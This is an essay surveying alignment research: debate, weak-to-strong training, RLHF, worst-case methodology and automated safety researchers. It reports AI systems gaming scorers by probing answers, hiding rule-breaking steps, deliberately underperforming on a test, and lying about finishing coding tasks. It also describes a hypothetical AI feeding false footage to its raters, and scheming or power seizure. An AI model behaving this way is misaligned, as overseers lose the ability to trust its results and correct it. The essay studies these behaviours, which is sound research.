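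Later studies of debate have had mixed results. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific topics. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. However, each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

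*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation that a student could use. In its experiments, a strong model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems, a critic commented on them, and a weaker judge decided whether they were right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

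Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the student could check both conditions before adding an AI critic to help the company's checker. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique would probably be enough.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI agents achieved the highest published PGR here. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

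The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to tune their methods to that test. Some cheated by changing their answer to one test question at a time and watching the score to learn which answer was correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but tasks that the agents hadn't worked on provide better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse.

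When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's full training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect their implementation was too simple. A reviewer who had seen only the 0.97 would have expected a much larger improvement. The main experiment also used a single pair of small models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other, so it can't show how well the method works when the gap is larger.

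In a follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. For every fault, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. No weak model supervises a strong one in this study, but the student could copy the last step by applying the finished recipe, unchanged, to a larger model. Chen and colleagues also found that methods tuned on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others, which is a warning for a project that relies on one set of 1,000 questions. (Their example of a benchmark for deception is MASK, so the doubts about role-play apply here as well.)

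A good result in any of these experiments supports a claim only about the models, task and gaps that the researchers tested. If the student's recipe has a PGR of 0.6 with three different supervisors, the student can reasonably expect something similar with a fourth whose score falls between theirs. Applying that result to a model that no specialist can check is a guess, and the student should say so in the proposal.

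Each kind of experiment also leaves out the problem the other one studies. The weak-to-strong studies gave the strong model no reason to mislead its supervisor. In AuditBench, the auditor was newer and probably more capable than the models it investigated, the reverse of what the mentor fears. A student with time for one more experiment could combine the two by having the small model write the answer key and using that key to train the copy that gives false answers about the drug.

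## Deciding what a failed answer should cost the proposal

If the student runs the experiment and the honesty recipe has no effect on the planted lie about the drug, the project has failed the lying question. The mentor still has to decide whether to turn the project down, which depends on what the failure would lead to and how much good the project does when the model is honest.

### Useless, reassuring or concealing

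"It wouldn't work on a deceptive model" can mean any of these:

- The work stops helping. The company uses the recipe, the model goes on lying about the drug, and the only loss is three months of one researcher's time.
- The work gives false reassurance. The company trusts the 5% error rate and releases a model that it would otherwise have tested further.
- The work makes the problem harder to see. Training removes the lies that people notice, and the model keeps the ones they don't.

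A reviewer can tell these failures apart by imagining that the student withdraws the result a year later. If the recipe was merely useless, nothing changes. If it falsely reassured people, the company can still run the tests it skipped, provided the model hasn't done any damage yet. But if training has hidden the problem, it stays hidden after the result is withdrawn, because the model itself has changed.

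The student can often fix false reassurance easily by rewriting the report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that every alignment result carry a blunt statement of its limits, such as "This holds under A, B, C; beyond that, uncertainty balloons". The student could write that the 5% applies only to questions where the model has nothing to gain from a false answer. Such a statement would not help if the training itself had hidden the model's lies.

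### Does training on human ratings hide problems?

Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, does this. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment strategy he knows of that actively breaks the loop of trial and error. People systematically overlook some mistakes, and training on their ratings favours those mistakes.

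Some invented figures show what he means. Before training, a chatbot gives 200 false answers per 1,000, and the raters recognise 150 of them. After training, it gives 70, and they recognise 10. Customers are much better off, but the share of false answers that raters miss has risen from 25% to 86%, and the number from 50 to 60. Anyone looking for the next problem to fix now has only the 10 recognised false answers to work from.

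Wentworth considers the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He agrees that this happens, and adds that the public often finds out about the problems only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities.

The best-known experiment on the question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that RLHF made models more convincing without making them better at the task. People who judged the models' programs were wrong 31.3% of the time before RLHF and 45.7% after.

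In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code. In the experiment's other task, models answered questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which automatically scored the answers during training, received none of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to give answers that merely sound plausible.

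They fixed these faults and switched to a newer model that could read whole stories. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near chance (50%). The misleading pattern, in which the judge's scores go up while accuracy goes down, disappeared. It did not return when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

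This doesn't refute the charge. Chandna and colleagues reran only one version of the story task and none of the tests on people, so they didn't retest the 45.7% figure. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on those problems. The original researchers reply in the same post that they deliberately limited what the judge knew, because real people don't have time to check a long article for every answer either. Both sides accept that training a model on people's approval gives it some incentive to mislead them.

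The two results are compatible if RLHF mainly teaches a model to mislead when the judge can't check the answer and the model can't find the right one. When the model can find it, giving the right answer seems to get a higher reward. Neither study covers the case that would worry a mentor most, where the model knows the right answer but the judge would prefer a wrong one.

If a project trains on ratings, the reviewer can ask the student to count both kinds of error. The student would have specialists check a random sample of answers from before and after training, including answers that the ordinary raters had approved. If the raters miss more errors after training, Wentworth's charge applies to this project, whatever the published experiments found.

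### What a failed answer costs

Once the reviewer knows what kind of failure it is, the sum over possible futures that divided Wentworth and Ngo shows how much it matters. If P(w) is the probability of a possible world w, and r(w) is the number of percentage points by which the project cuts the risk of catastrophe there, then:

Value = Σ P(w) × r(w)

Suppose problems stay visible in 60% of worlds, and in the other 40% the model is deceptive or its capabilities jump. Project X fails the two-question test, and Project Y passes but is a long shot. (The numbers are invented and far too big for a three-month project. Only their relative sizes matter.)

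| Project | Worlds where problems stay visible (60%) | Worlds with deception or a jump (40%) | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Cuts risk by 0.2 points | No effect | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Y | No effect | One chance in ten of cutting risk by 2 points | 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.08 |
| X, if the visible worlds hold very little risk | Cuts risk by 0.05 points | No effect | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |

With the first set of numbers, X is the better project even though it fails the test. Y would need a 15% chance of working to match it. With the numbers in the bottom row, Y is much better than X, and would still be better with a 4% chance of working.

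"No effect" assumes that X merely stops helping. If X instead gives false reassurance that raises the risk in the second group by 0.1 points, it loses 0.04 and is worth the same as Y. If the risk rises by 0.3 points, X is worth nothing.

Hiding problems can do far more harm, because it shifts probability from worlds where problems stay visible to worlds where they don't. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% in the first group and 30% in the second. If X shifts just half a percentage point of probability this way, it adds 0.005 × 25 = 0.125 percentage points of risk, which cancels all the good it does. So Wentworth is right to treat hiding problems as a much more serious charge than uselessness, and a reviewer who makes that charge needs better evidence than one who only says a project wouldn't help.

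### The assumption behind aiming at hard cases

Wentworth's advice to aim at the worlds where trial and error fails depends on the bottom row of the table. He says that where iterative design works, "we probably survive". That could mean a 98% or a 99.95% chance of survival, and the difference determines whether his advice holds. If the risk in the visible worlds is 2%, X has to remove a tenth of it to be worth 0.12. If the risk is 0.05%, X would be worth only 0.03 even if it removed all of it.

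Since he expects companies to fix visible problems anyway, the relevant number is the risk that remains after they do, which nobody has measured. A mentor who turns down X on these grounds should at least give a rough estimate of that risk, so that the student can argue with it.

The split between the two groups is just as uncertain. In the first two rows, X and Y each cut risk by an average of 0.2 points in their own group, so the better project is the one whose group is more likely. A student who gives the visible worlds a 60% probability and a mentor who gives them 40% will prefer different projects, even if neither has made a mistake.

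Disagreements that large are normal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn the possibilities as a chart with five labelled levels. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls the question of where we are on that chart a major reason experts disagree so widely.

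Evidence can move these estimates a little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests treating trouble with deception, cheating and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as a sign that alignment is hard, and treating fixes that keep working on larger models as a sign that it is easier. Until there is much more of this evidence, it makes sense to run the calculation with both people's numbers. If X wins on both, they don't need to settle their disagreement.

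### Worlds in between

Dividing worlds into two groups also assumes that feedback either works or fails, when it can work more or less well, as Ngo objected to Wentworth. Some problems show up late, or only in one conversation in a thousand, or only to a specialist.

We can add a middle group to the numbers least favourable to X. Problems stay visible in 60% of worlds, where X cuts risk by 0.05 points. They are partly visible in another 25%, where risk is higher and a little extra feedback might decide the outcome, so we assume X cuts risk there by 0.3 points. In the last 15%, X has no effect. X is now worth 0.03 + 0.075 = 0.105, which puts it ahead again even if Y keeps its full 0.08.

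A project can also make a problem more visible. One reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that researchers can often restate a problem that looks impossible to iterate on so that iteration becomes possible. The reader's example was eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano's group formulated in a way that lets researchers try toy solutions and look for counterexamples. Wentworth agreed that this is one of the main approaches, and said it is why he values interpretability.

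Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research treats difficulty as continuous in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Suppose humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

The slope of this curve is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. The same small amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

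Shlegeris concludes that people who think catastrophe is less likely than not should concentrate on worlds somewhat worse than they expect, and that those who think it is more likely than not should concentrate on somewhat better ones. So a very pessimistic mentor has less reason than an optimistic one to insist on the hardest case. But the curve is only an assumption, and it treats progress as a single quantity, when progress on visible faults may not help at all against a deceptive model.

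### Christiano's worst-case standard

All of this assumes that the project has failed one of the questions, but leaves open how hard a reviewer should look for a failure before recording one.

Christiano set a very demanding standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He thinks of a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. If he can, he rejects the method and looks for another. He also rejects methods that would leave the AI unable to compete with AIs trained less carefully.

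Christiano's first example is a form of training on human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras would show if it followed various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and feeds them false footage, which can look better than any future the AI could really bring about. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but he counts it against the method because he can't find anything that rules it out.

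He also expects a failure story to be plausible in detail. In one of his stories, an AI simulated the world at the level of atoms, which turned out to be impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. He replaced it with a less extreme version that held up, then went back to work on the training method. A mentor who asks a student "but what if the model does this?" should also expect to fill in the details.

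He gives three reasons for working this way. It is usually quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He can use simple, extreme examples, since the method has to handle those too. And a method that holds up across a wide range of stories has a good chance of working however AI turns out.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that meets this standard at 25–50%. Those odds are acceptable for a research programme, especially as he expected a failed search to turn up simple cases that show why alignment is hard. But a standard that any strategy may never meet would be a strange entry requirement for every proposal that reaches a mentor.

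He didn't use it as one. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work mattered, so he wanted theoretical and practical work to go on in parallel. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm, he expected the practical effort to end up orders of magnitude larger.

The standard also takes judgment to apply. Rohin Shah asked in the comments how Christiano could tell when a failure story was good enough to make him start over. Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until he can show that it isn't. Shah liked the general method but doubted he could apply it himself, because "the model meets a situation nobody considered and does something terrible" seems to work against any proposal. Christiano's answer was to keep asking for detail: what the model had learned, what the situation was, and why the combination would kill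 anyone.

### Five levels of caution

Another commenter on *My research methodology* placed the methodology on a scale of five standards. The right-hand column below applies each standard to the claim that the honesty recipe reduces false answers on questions nobody checks.

| Standard | Accept a plan when | The honesty recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Someone can tell a story about how it works | Passes |
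| Typical case | People have tried hard to find failures, and failure doesn't look like the most likely outcome | Probably passes for the company's next model |
| Worst case | People have tried hard and can't find a plausible failure | Fails, because the model may recognise test questions |
| Ordinary paranoia | They can't find a failure that is even logically and physically possible | Fails for the same reason |
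| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the plan won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true | Fails, because nobody can support the premise that the model is honest |

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the naive standard, and the better ones at the typical case. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia, since plausibility is a matter of degree. He saw the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. Once people have tried for long enough to break a plan and failed, they can start to write down why it can't be broken. He expected the work to rely more on experiments and less on theory the further they went in that direction.

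The biggest practical difference is between the second row and the third. If a student and a mentor can't agree about a proposal, it may simply be because one puts it in the second row and the other in the third.

### Demski's coins

Demski's version of builder and breaker lets the builder argue for a probability. In a reply under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski imagines a builder who says that at least one of several coins will come up heads, and a breaker who answers that they might all come up tails. With billions of coins, nobody needs to worry about that outcome. With ten, its chance is 1 in 1,024, which Demski thinks might be high enough to reject the proposal.

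Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure should count against a proposal presumably depends on how bad the failure would be. That chance is excellent if the failure is a chatbot getting a boiling point wrong, but alarming if it is losing control of an AI.

Demski was answering a critic, writing as TurnTrout, who worried that people treat a breaker's speculation as settled and then contort their plans to avoid the failure it describes. His example was an AI that developers reward for approaching diamonds, which might come to value either diamonds or the reward. A breaker tends to conclude that simple reward training won't work. TurnTrout would rather ask which training conditions lead to which result, and thinks experiments on today's models could narrow this down a good deal.

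Demski agreed that the builder's next move can be to test the assumption. He admitted to a bias against such tests, because he doesn't see how to apply their results to much more capable systems with any confidence. He compared it to working out what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. The mentor's two worries are versions of this problem, since an experiment can settle an assumption about the next model but leave it open for the one after a capability jump.

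### Which standard for which contribution

Probabilities are useful for the coins because nothing is trying to control how they land, but they stop being useful against an adversary. Shlegeris makes this distinction about AI. A misaligned model looks for a way past its safeguards, so blocking most of the ways achieves very little. But the training process that produced the model has no goal of producing an unsafe one, so if half the models it might produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris himself confused these two cases until shortly before he wrote the post.

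So the worst-case standard suits work that has to hold while something searches for its weak points, and probabilities suit most of the rest.

| Contribution | Suitable standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard meant to contain a deceptive model | Worst case | The model only has to find one gap |
| A safeguard against ordinary mistakes | Probabilistic | Nobody is looking for the gaps |
| A test that decides whether a company releases a model | Worst case for a pass | A deceptive model is trying to pass |
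| Evidence that a problem exists | Ordinary scientific standards | One sound example is enough |
| A theorem | A correct proof, then a probability that its assumptions hold | The proof covers only models that meet the assumptions |
| A tool, or training for the researcher | The expected-value calculation | Its value depends on later work |

A capability jump complicates the second row. The reviewer can still use probabilities, because the jump doesn't create an opponent, but numbers measured on the current model may not apply after the jump.

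Which row applies depends largely on what the student claims. If the honesty recipe is supposed to stop a deceptive model from lying, the reviewer should apply the worst-case standard, which the recipe has already failed because of the planted lie. If the student claims only that the next two chat models will make fewer honest mistakes, a probability is enough and the project can probably go ahead. But then nobody at the company can later cite the recipe as a reason to trust a model with access to the company's systems.

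## Useful research that the test wrongly rejects

A mentor who rejected the honesty project because the recipe had no effect on the planted lie would also have rejected a method that needs few resources and cuts a chat model's false answers by three quarters. If that method would have done some good, the rejection was wrong.

Wrong rejections are hard to count because a project that nobody does produces no results. A mentor's approval of a useless project is easier to notice, since somebody eventually sees the disappointing result. The best evidence of wrong rejections comes from work that people did despite the objections.

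### Doubts that an experiment could settle

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the method pushes the builder toward contorted plans over several rounds. The breaker raises a danger that may or may not be real, the builder drops every plan exposed to it, and the breaker raises another. Turner thinks the builder eventually ends up searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", and may have dropped a simple plan that would have worked.

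In his example of rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, Turner imagined a model already trained on a lot of human data. He guessed that it would start out with a concept of diamonds but no detailed picture of its own training, so the first rewards would strengthen the diamond concept. He admitted he could be wrong, but researchers could check by finding the concepts the model uses to make decisions and seeing which ones the rewards strengthen.

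If developers had to pick a scheme tomorrow, Turner would accept the current probabilities. He objects to using them to decide whether an approach deserves more work, because that work might change the probabilities.

Demski answered that the builder may contest any counterexample, including with arguments like Turner's. He thinks of the method as a search, in which a counterexample makes one branch look less promising but the builder can return to that branch later. He suspected Turner had noticed that people who use the method tend to treat counterexamples as conclusive and never go back. Turner agreed that he was criticising the method as he remembered people, including himself, practising it.

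They still disagreed about diamonds. Demski expects a large enough network to contain, from the start, some part that models the training process, so training has to select against that part. Turner replied that this argument would count against any training signal, even a perfect one. He left open that the model might deceive people eventually, but denied that it would do so early, while its aims were still forming. The disagreement came down to whether training favours models without that part, and Demski said he would consider the problem of deception basically solved if he had good reason to think it does.

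Demski also describes the builder and the breaker as partners who each guard against a different error. When a mentor plays the breaker and a student the builder, the student has to prevent wrong rejections, but students often lack the experience or confidence to argue back.

A small calculation shows what a mentor can lose by treating a doubt as final. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks and, if its main assumption is true, produces something worth 30 weeks of a researcher's time. The mentor gives the assumption a 30% chance. The expected return is 9 weeks, which is less than the project costs, so the mentor says no. But suppose the student could find out in 2 weeks whether the assumption is true, and do the project only if it is. The expected gain is then:

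0.3 × (30 − 12) − 2 = 3.4 weeks

The pilot is worth doing as long as the assumption has at least an 11% chance of being true. (These numbers are invented, and real pilots are rarely so conclusive.)

The best reply is Demski's doubt that we can predict what later models will be like from current ones. This is a serious problem for a pilot study meant to support a claim about superintelligence, but a much smaller one if the claim is about a company's next two chat models.

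### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth worries about nearly the opposite, that researchers choose problems because they can get results on them. In his 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small, tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. When this selection repeats across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

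A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this choice, perhaps by saying that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth expects that if someone argues her out of one justification, she will soon find another.

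A mentor should be careful with this story, because Carol's justifications are also the most sensible answers a student could give after failing the two-question test, and sometimes they are true. A mentor who treats them only as symptoms of flinching can't recognise a good justification. Wentworth concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He doesn't argue in the postmortem that they aren't, and refers readers to his earlier essays and to Soares's review of research plans.

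Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Wentworth was far too confident about both topics. Kidd suggested that iterative design often "fails" because people stop at the first apparent hurdle. A proof that no solution exists would be a good reason to drop a whole approach, but nobody had one for debate or latent knowledge. He compared the situation to the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities), which is hard in general but may have fast methods for restricted versions.

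Kidd thinks more people should learn to play builder and breaker, and credits Wentworth with teaching it well at MATS. But he wants students to turn the breaker's objection into an experiment on a leading model, a skill he considers the scarcest in the field. He hopes a combination of partial methods will be good enough to make AI systems that can safely help with the rest of the problem. Kidd has a stake in this, since MATS trains the kind of researcher Wentworth complained about, but his point about missing proofs holds regardless.

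### What happened to debate

Kidd's two examples of progress were a training method that makes models more robust against persistent harmful behaviours and a study of debate. In the debate study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge who hadn't read a story could answer questions about it by following a debate between two models that had. The stories were science fiction, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debate ran for three rounds, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story.

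For comparison, some judges had no help, and others questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. At least on these questions, a skilled debater gained more from arguing for the correct answer than from being free to mislead.

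The study gave only a limited answer to the mentor's questions. One debater always defended a false answer, but only because the researchers had told it to, and it couldn't pass off an invented quotation as a verified one. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, whereas a model after a capability jump might have read the same material as its judge but understand it much better.

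Later results have been mixed, according to the history in Carro and colleagues' paper. Another 2024 study found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics that were no better than their judge didn't consistently beat a judge answering directly either.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges made a significant difference. When similar judges discussed a question, minority judges who were initially right gave in to the majority more often than those who were initially wrong. In more varied panels, those who were initially wrong gave in more often.

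Researchers have also started training models through debate. In one 2026 study, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that debate makes models exploit their scoring less than ordinary training on AI feedback does.

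So a mentor who had turned Bob away would have lost useful research. Researchers now know several conditions under which debate fails, and they have one promising use for it in training. Nobody has shown that debate restrains a deceptive model far more capable than its judge, and Wentworth could fairly say that he predicts a steady supply of papers from easy work. That objection is weaker against the reward-hacking result, because developers could use it even if debate never works on models much stronger than today's.

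### How people judged the postmortem later

Reviewers on the forum LessWrong disagreed sharply about the postmortem. One gave it −4 points, saying that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". This reviewer also thought that Wentworth got facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, and that he spent 80% of the post complaining that other people's taste differed from his. A second reviewer disliked the guesses about opponents' psychology and found the proposed solution, recruiting smarter people, uninteresting.

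A third reviewer gave it +4 and found the accounts of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought Wentworth was wrong to assume that good work has to start from the big problem, since people with well-developed taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference the postmortem had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He thinks mathematical theory is neglected and may be crucial, but he also sees many scenarios in which it arrives too late and ordinary methods succeed.

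The best defence of Wentworth's position, made in reply to that organiser, is that although mainstream work is valuable, far fewer people work on theory, so one more researcher probably adds more there. This seems like a good reason to steer a student who could do either towards theory, but it doesn't help much with a student who has a workable plan for debate and no idea where to start on theory.

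### Probably doomed and certainly doomed

Wentworth had challenged Max Harms's plan for correctable AI. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms says they agree that the plan probably wouldn't work, but that only Wentworth is sure it wouldn't.

Harms imagines an AI roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working together, which its developers have trained, imperfectly, to accept correction. They watch it closely and try to improve it step by step. He puts the chance that a sudden jump in capability ruins the plan at 25%, that deception does at 50%, and that confusion about what "accepting correction" really means does at 70%. Treating these as independent, he gets:

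0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud, and says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless. But odds that are far too low for switching on a powerful AI can be reasonable for a research direction, because researchers can work on the weakest part. If they reduced the 70% to 40%, the chance of success would double to 22.5%. A mentor who marks the plan as "fails both questions" would miss this room for improvement.

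In his reply, Wentworth questions whether people should try to learn from such tests at all. He argues that developers can reward an AI for output that looks like an honest search of its own mind for problems, but they can't select directly for the real search, which may be harder than faking it. More generally, he thinks that when people use something easy to measure as a guide to something hard to measure, they usually misunderstand how the two are related, so he would rather they ignored the easy measurement.

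Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test might be cheating or using a shortcut, but each harder and more varied test the student passes is still some evidence that they know algebra.

The disputed experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people supports both of them. The original researchers seem not to have measured quite what they thought, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll could discover this only because someone had run the experiment.

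### Work that pays off early

Some projects would fail on a dangerous model but could achieve their purpose before one exists. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made this case for studying scheming in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that models had become just capable enough to scheme but were still bad at hiding it. He urged researchers to start immediately, and according to the interview's summary, they had perhaps one to three years left to do this work.

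In one of Apollo's tests, models could work out that they would lose their mathematical ability if they scored too well, and some decided to underperform. As Hobbhahn retold it, one model reasoned, in text anyone could read, that it knew all ten answers and would get six wrong on purpose to look realistic.

Reading a model's reasoning fails the test because it wouldn't work on a model that concealed its plans. But researchers can use it now to learn what makes models scheme and which kinds of training reduce scheming, and some of that knowledge should remain useful after the method stops working. Hobbhahn's warning also looks sound so far, given AISI's December 2026 findings on monitoring. Rejecting this work in 2025 could have meant losing the best opportunity to do it.

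A defender of the test can reply that lessons from clumsy schemers may not apply to skilled ones, and even the clumsy ones' reasoning was not always easy to understand. Hobbhahn quoted a passage of reasoning full of phrases like "disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible" and said he didn't know what it meant. He suggests developing many different ways of detecting scheming and never training against some of them, so that researchers can use those to check whether a model has merely learned to fool the others. He said the field was very far from having this.

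Joe Carlsmith argued more broadly in 2025 that researchers should aim first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. In his view, building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and may be much easier. Once it exists, it can do a lot of the remaining work quickly. If he is right, a method that keeps such an AI trustworthy could be extremely valuable even if it would fail on anything smarter, so surviving an unlimited capability jump is the wrong standard for judging it.

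Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support for this view. In the study, 28 experienced safety researchers were asked for ideas on the same kinds of faults that AI agents were trying to fix. On all seven faults that the researchers had ideas for, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

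The comparison favoured the agents, which could test and improve their methods while the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, some used training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The amount of cheating the monitors missed is unknown.

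The obvious objection to Carlsmith's plan is that it needs honest assistants. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a version in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next isn't scheming, and points out that this works only if the first isn't scheming. Even if each judgment had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting five in a row right would be only 77%. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the systems would share training data and methods.

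The same paper argues that even honest assistants could mislead people badly, partly for the reason Wentworth gives against RLHF. It also cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks 29% of the time.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He treats scheming as a separate and very serious way for the plan to fail, and thinks work on judging abstract arguments, which no experiment can settle, will be harder to hand over. One commenter questioned whether there would be a useful period, since a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities might find it easier to seize power than to do good alignment research. Carlsmith granted this was possible but didn't consider it the main case.

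A project that relies on being useful early still has to address the possibility of lying, but for the assistant people would actually use. If a student wants to make next year's coding assistant better at safety research, the reviewer should ask how anyone would notice if that assistant did poor work, as GPT-6 Astra did.

### General science and evidence for policy

Mentors can also underrate work whose uses nobody can list in advance. Finding out how a network stores facts may help with lie detection, training methods, or something nobody has proposed yet. The two-question test doesn't count this potential, because it can only be applied to a specific use.

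Defenders of the test can reply that experiments alone don't produce understanding. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would presumably confirm both. The commenter attributed the difference to one group's false assumption about what it was measuring, which more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal, and expected some alignment experiments to have the same flaw. A reviewer can reasonably ask a student who wants to do general science which explanations the experiment could rule out.

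Research can also be useful because it influences policy. The ILIAD organiser thought that frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, though not deep science, probably influence policy much more than long theoretical essays. A demonstration can do this even if the model is weak and the method would never catch a model that was better at deception.

But another commenter on Carlsmith's argument asked how many public sceptics had ever changed their position because of an experiment. The commenter doubted that new evidence alone would change many minds, because experts tend to remember their past predictions as more accurate than they were. The commenter suggested that two experts who disagree design an experiment together, predict different results, and agree beforehand that the loser will concede in public. A student who says that a project will persuade policymakers could similarly name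 one sceptic and ask what result would change that person's mind.

### When immediately useful work backfires

Arguments from early payoff have a troubling history, according to Richard Ngo's August 2026 essay *What just happened?*. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers sped up AI a great deal while believing, or at least saying, that they were making it safer.

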